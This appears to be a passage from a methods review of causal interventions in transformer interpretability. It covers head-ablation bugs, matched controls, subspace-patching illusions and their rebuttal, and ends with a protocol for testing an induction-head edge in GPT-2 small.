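Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an example of the first problem in existing code for ablating heads. In each layer, GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers for each of its 12 heads, joins them into one vector of 768 numbers, and multiplies this by an output matrix. The code set 64 of the 768 numbers to zero after the multiplication. By then each number contained contributions from all 12 heads, so the code removed a small part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. It should have set the head's own 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication.

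Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. Each prompt contains four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the right continuation is the fourth word. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how far the ablation lowered the log-probability of that word. The two versions' results were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads didn't overlap. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again didn't overlap. Both versions change the output, so a researcher can't detect the mistake from the numbers alone.

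Huang's corrected code has automatic tests to check that it changes only the intended numbers and that removing the intervention restores the original output. An edge test can include similar checks. Replacing the sender's output with identical values should leave every logit unchanged. Replacing it with different values in the receiver's key input should change the receiver's key from the normal run, but not its query or value.

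An edge test should also hold the heads between the sender and receiver at their stored outputs. Otherwise, it also measures indirect paths through those heads. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) lets these heads respond, and acknowledges that its scores therefore include indirect paths and don't establish direct communication between two heads.

### Held-out prompts and matched controls

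The head with the largest effect out of 144 probably ranks first partly by chance. Huang therefore split 200 copying prompts into two halves before measuring any effects, chose five heads using the first half, and tested them on the second. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model and another 1,000 from the same layers as the chosen heads.

| Heads | Average fall in log-probability when one is removed (nats) |
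|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 |
| Random heads | 0.029 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

None of the random sets reached 0.412, which is good evidence that removing the chosen heads damages copying more than removing arbitrary heads does. The held-out prompts rule out luck with particular prompts, but they came from the same generator, so they don't show that the effect extends to other kinds of text.

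Huang also tested whether the damage was specific to copying by comparing it with simple addition. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the additions, so its accuracy on addition couldn't fall, but the log-probability of the right answer could still change on both tasks. The chosen heads affected copying more than addition by 0.139 nats, compared with 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). In a larger run that Huang had committed in advance to reporting, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). Intervening on these heads may therefore damage the model's predictions in general. In DistilGPT2, however, the difference was 0.492 nats, clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.001).

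Addition isn't an ideal comparison, because the model is bad at it. The right answer had an average log-probability of −7.44 nats, against −0.83 for copying, and a change in the log-probability of such an unlikely answer may have little to do with arithmetic. The specificity test would be easier to interpret with a task that the model does about as well as copying.

Even a specific effect on copying wouldn't show that these five heads are induction heads, and Huang doesn't claim that they are. Three of them are in the first layer, where they can't receive input from earlier heads, so those three can't be the receivers in the standard induction circuit.

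### Matching edges instead of heads

Huang tested heads and so used other heads as controls. An edge test has to use other edges, or other replacements on the same edge.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Same receiver, another sender from the sender's layer | Whether it matters which head wrote the information |
| Same sender, another receiver from the receiver's layer | Whether it matters which head reads it |
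| Another sender and receiver from the same two layers | Whether the effect is larger than is typical at this depth |
| Same edge, with a replacement that changes different information | Whether the effect depends on what the edge is supposed to carry |

A fair control changes the receiver's key by about as much as the tested edge does. If the counterfactual replaces "Dursley" with "Wesley", a head that doesn't attend to the changed token writes the same thing at "ley" in both prompts. Patching its edge changes nothing, so the tested edge can easily show a larger effect. The researcher should also exclude other previous-token heads from the random controls and test them separately, because they may do the same job as the tested head.

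*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) copies head outputs from a donor prompt into another prompt to restore the model's behaviour, and it uses two controls. The first tests whether the choice of heads matters by patching the same number of heads from outside the set with significant effects. The second tests whether the copied content matters by patching the original heads from a donor prompt that has the same rule but different random tokens. The study attributes an effect to the circuit only if it is larger than the effects of both controls.

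*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) uses a stricter test of what a single route between two token positions carries. The route is supposed to carry a variable D, while two other variables, N and B, also affect the answer. Replacing the keys and values that the output position reads from D's position moved the answer towards the donor's when the donor prompt had a different D, but not when it differed only in N or B. This is much better evidence about what the route carries than damage after an ablation would be.

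An edge test also needs enough controls to make a small p-value possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that with $B$ random controls, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. A layer of GPT-2 small has only 11 heads besides the sender, so a test that varies only the sender within its layer can't give a p-value below 1/12, or about 0.083. Varying the sender and receiver together gives 121 controls and lowers the minimum to about 0.008.

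*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study that found apparent brain responses in a dead salmon because the researchers ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Searches for edges have the same problem. If none of the 28,512 candidate edges between heads in GPT-2 small had any effect, about 1,400 would still pass a test at p < 0.05. Choosing one edge on one set of prompts and testing only that edge on another set avoids this. The paper also recommends running the same analysis on a model with randomised weights. A search that finds a convincing induction circuit in such a model is faulty.

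### Activating a dormant pathway

Some experiments replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If $h$ is the original activation, $h'$ the activation on another prompt and $v$ a vector of length one, the patched activation is

$$h + \big((h'-h)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

A patch of this kind can produce exactly the expected output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

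$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the signal. The table shows what happens when the original input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
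| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the first or second unit alone doesn't change the output. Patching the mixed direction changes it to 5 because the patch spreads the inputs' difference in the first unit over both units. The second unit then has a value of 2, which no input produces, and the output doubles it. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the mixed direction carries $x$.

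Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They applied DAS to the 3,072 neurons of the layer-8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the circuit. The MLP's output matrix maps these 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 of them have no effect on anything later in the model.

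They patched between prompts with the two names in opposite order and measured how much this reduced the logit difference in favour of the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. For comparison, they also trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8.

| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
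| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the name movers' queries don't read it. Without their disconnected parts, the residual stream direction kept most of its effect, but the MLP direction did not. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name. The test prompts used different names, objects and templates from the training prompts, so a held-out test alone would not have exposed the problem. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which makes it hard to argue that such directions reflect something the MLP learned.

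### The dispute over the word "illusion"

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It argues that these directions reflect how the network actually represents information. Activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction with a disconnected part isn't automatically suspect.

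They argue that the test can also reject a good explanation. In the toy network, the direction of the third unit does carry the signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change. But rescaling the vector to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, moves the output to 5, the full change, whereas Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss of effect larger. The illusory direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, because only one direction in the hidden units affects the output. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

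Their criticisms of the experiments are stronger. Patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the other name on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. But patching one component among several should be expected to change few answers, so the low rate doesn't make a 46.7% fall in the logit difference meaningless. They also object that in a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so it could have learned simply to return the other prompt's answer. This objection doesn't apply to the indirect object experiment.

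Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that a patch along one direction would separate them. They consider this less likely, partly because of the result with random weights. Wu and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that this MLP carries hardly any information about the position of the names, so the two groups agree on the point that matters most for a circuit claim.

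A simple control for this problem, from Tanyel and Ayvaz's *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), is to patch the whole activation at the same place. They prove that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In Makelov and colleagues' MLP, the rest would have to contribute about −55%.

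On almost all tasks, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions trained by DAS with its usual objective had a larger effect than the whole activation just before the output. In one example, a single direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole activation did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training the direction to match the full effect of the input, so most of it comes from training the direction to have a large effect.

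Ordinary path patching replaces everything the sender contributes to the receiver, so it doesn't require choosing a direction. An experiment that patches only one direction within an edge should compare the result with full replacement and with patching random directions like those Franco and Crovella used. If patching the direction has a larger effect than full replacement, the excess isn't evidence that the direction carries the information.

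### Activations that no text produces

Unnatural activations can also arise without any training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a network sorts vectors into classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to an example of B changes the network's decision to A, but in one of the example's two cases the change comes entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural example of either class. The same patch can also seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

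Grant and colleagues found that three common interventions moved activations away from their natural distribution. They stress that this doesn't make the conclusions wrong, since a change that doesn't affect later layers is usually harmless. They recommend reporting how far the activations moved and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

Zero ablation is risky because a head's output is rarely zero on real text, and Huang lists it as a limitation of the copying experiment. Path patching with a counterfactual prompt is safer but still carries some risk, because the patched key combines a record of "Wes" from one run with everything else from another. If a second head also recorded "Durs", the key contains two incompatible records of the preceding token. Repeating the test with an average in place of the counterfactual value would show whether the effect depends on this combination.

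*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score responses, automatically flags patched activations whose Mahalanobis distance from normal ones is above 2. This distance measures how far an activation lies from the normal average, relative to the usual spread in each direction. A threshold of 2 is too low for attention keys. If normal keys follow a 64-dimensional Gaussian distribution, a typical one has a distance of about $\sqrt{64}=8$, so the check would flag almost all of them. A better check compares the patched keys with keys from other normal runs.

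### Effects that depend on other components

A circuit description often combines effects that researchers measured one at a time, although a head's effect may change when an earlier head does. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this on an S-inhibition head and a name mover. Let $y(a,b)$ be the logit difference when the S-inhibition head outputs $a$ and the name mover outputs $b$. With $a_0$ and $b_0$ for the original outputs and $a'$ and $b'$ for the replacements, they measured

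$$\big[y(a',b')-y(a',b_0)\big]-\big[y(a_0,b')-y(a_0,b_0)\big].$$

This measures how much the name mover's effect changes when the S-inhibition head changes. Patching one head at a time doesn't provide the two runs in the first bracket. In the median run, the name mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. Kadu and colleagues then set criteria in advance for 24 new prompts, and all eight sentence templates met them.

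The name mover's measured effect changed little when the S-inhibition head changed, which suggests that the measurement can be reused. The experiment doesn't test the edge between the two heads, because it fixes the name mover's output. The comparison with control heads was also inconclusive, so the small change may not be specific to this pair. Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory.

### A protocol for the induction edge

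Suppose a search suggests that a particular previous-token head feeds a particular induction head's key. A full test could go as follows.

1. Divide the prompts into two sets with different tokens and sentence templates. Use the first set to choose the edge, the counterfactuals and the matched controls. Before running anything on the second set, write down the direction and minimum size of each expected effect. For example, attention from the second "Durs" to "ley" should fall by at least a third on average, and by more than it does for 95% of the control edges. The exact thresholds are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance prevents the researcher from adjusting them to fit the results.
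2. Check that replacing the sender's output with itself changes nothing. Then check that the real replacement changes only the induction head's key, and that the patched keys aren't unusually far from normal ones.
3. On the held-out prompts, replace the record of "Durs" in the key with a record of "Wes". Record the induction head's attention scores and weights. Attention to "ley" should fall.
4. In the same runs, measure the loss on "ley", and measure induction loss on repeated random tokens with a similar replacement. Both should rise. Calculate the induction head's direct contribution as well, in case self-repair hides the effect.
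5. Make the same kind of replacement on unrelated text with nothing to copy, and measure the next-token KL divergence. It should be much smaller than at positions where copying works.
6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the matched edges, and with a counterfactual that changes "Vernon" but keeps "Dursley". The effects should be much smaller.
7. Reverse the test. Run the model on "Vernon Wesley and Petunia Durs", and put what the previous-token head wrote on the original prompt into the induction head's key at "ley". Attention to "ley" should rise, and the loss on "ley" should fall.

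Several results would weaken the claim or limit it.

| Result on held-out prompts | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Matched edges have similar effects | There is no evidence that this particular edge matters |
| Changing "Vernon" has as large an effect as changing "Durs" | The edge isn't specific to the preceding token |
| KL on unrelated text is as large as where copying works | The effect may be general damage, or the edge may have other uses |
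| Attention falls but neither loss rises | Only the claim about attention has support |
| Replacing the record has an effect but restoring it doesn't | The key probably needs other inputs too |

The strongest evidence against the claim would be that the induction head's attention scores and weights don't change in step 3, even though the replacement clearly changed the key. The researcher should then replace the record of "Durs" from all earlier components at once. If attention to "ley" falls, the head uses the record but doesn't depend on this sender for it. If attention still doesn't change, the textbook account is wrong for this head, which must find "ley" another way, perhaps by using the position of the first "Durs" in its query.
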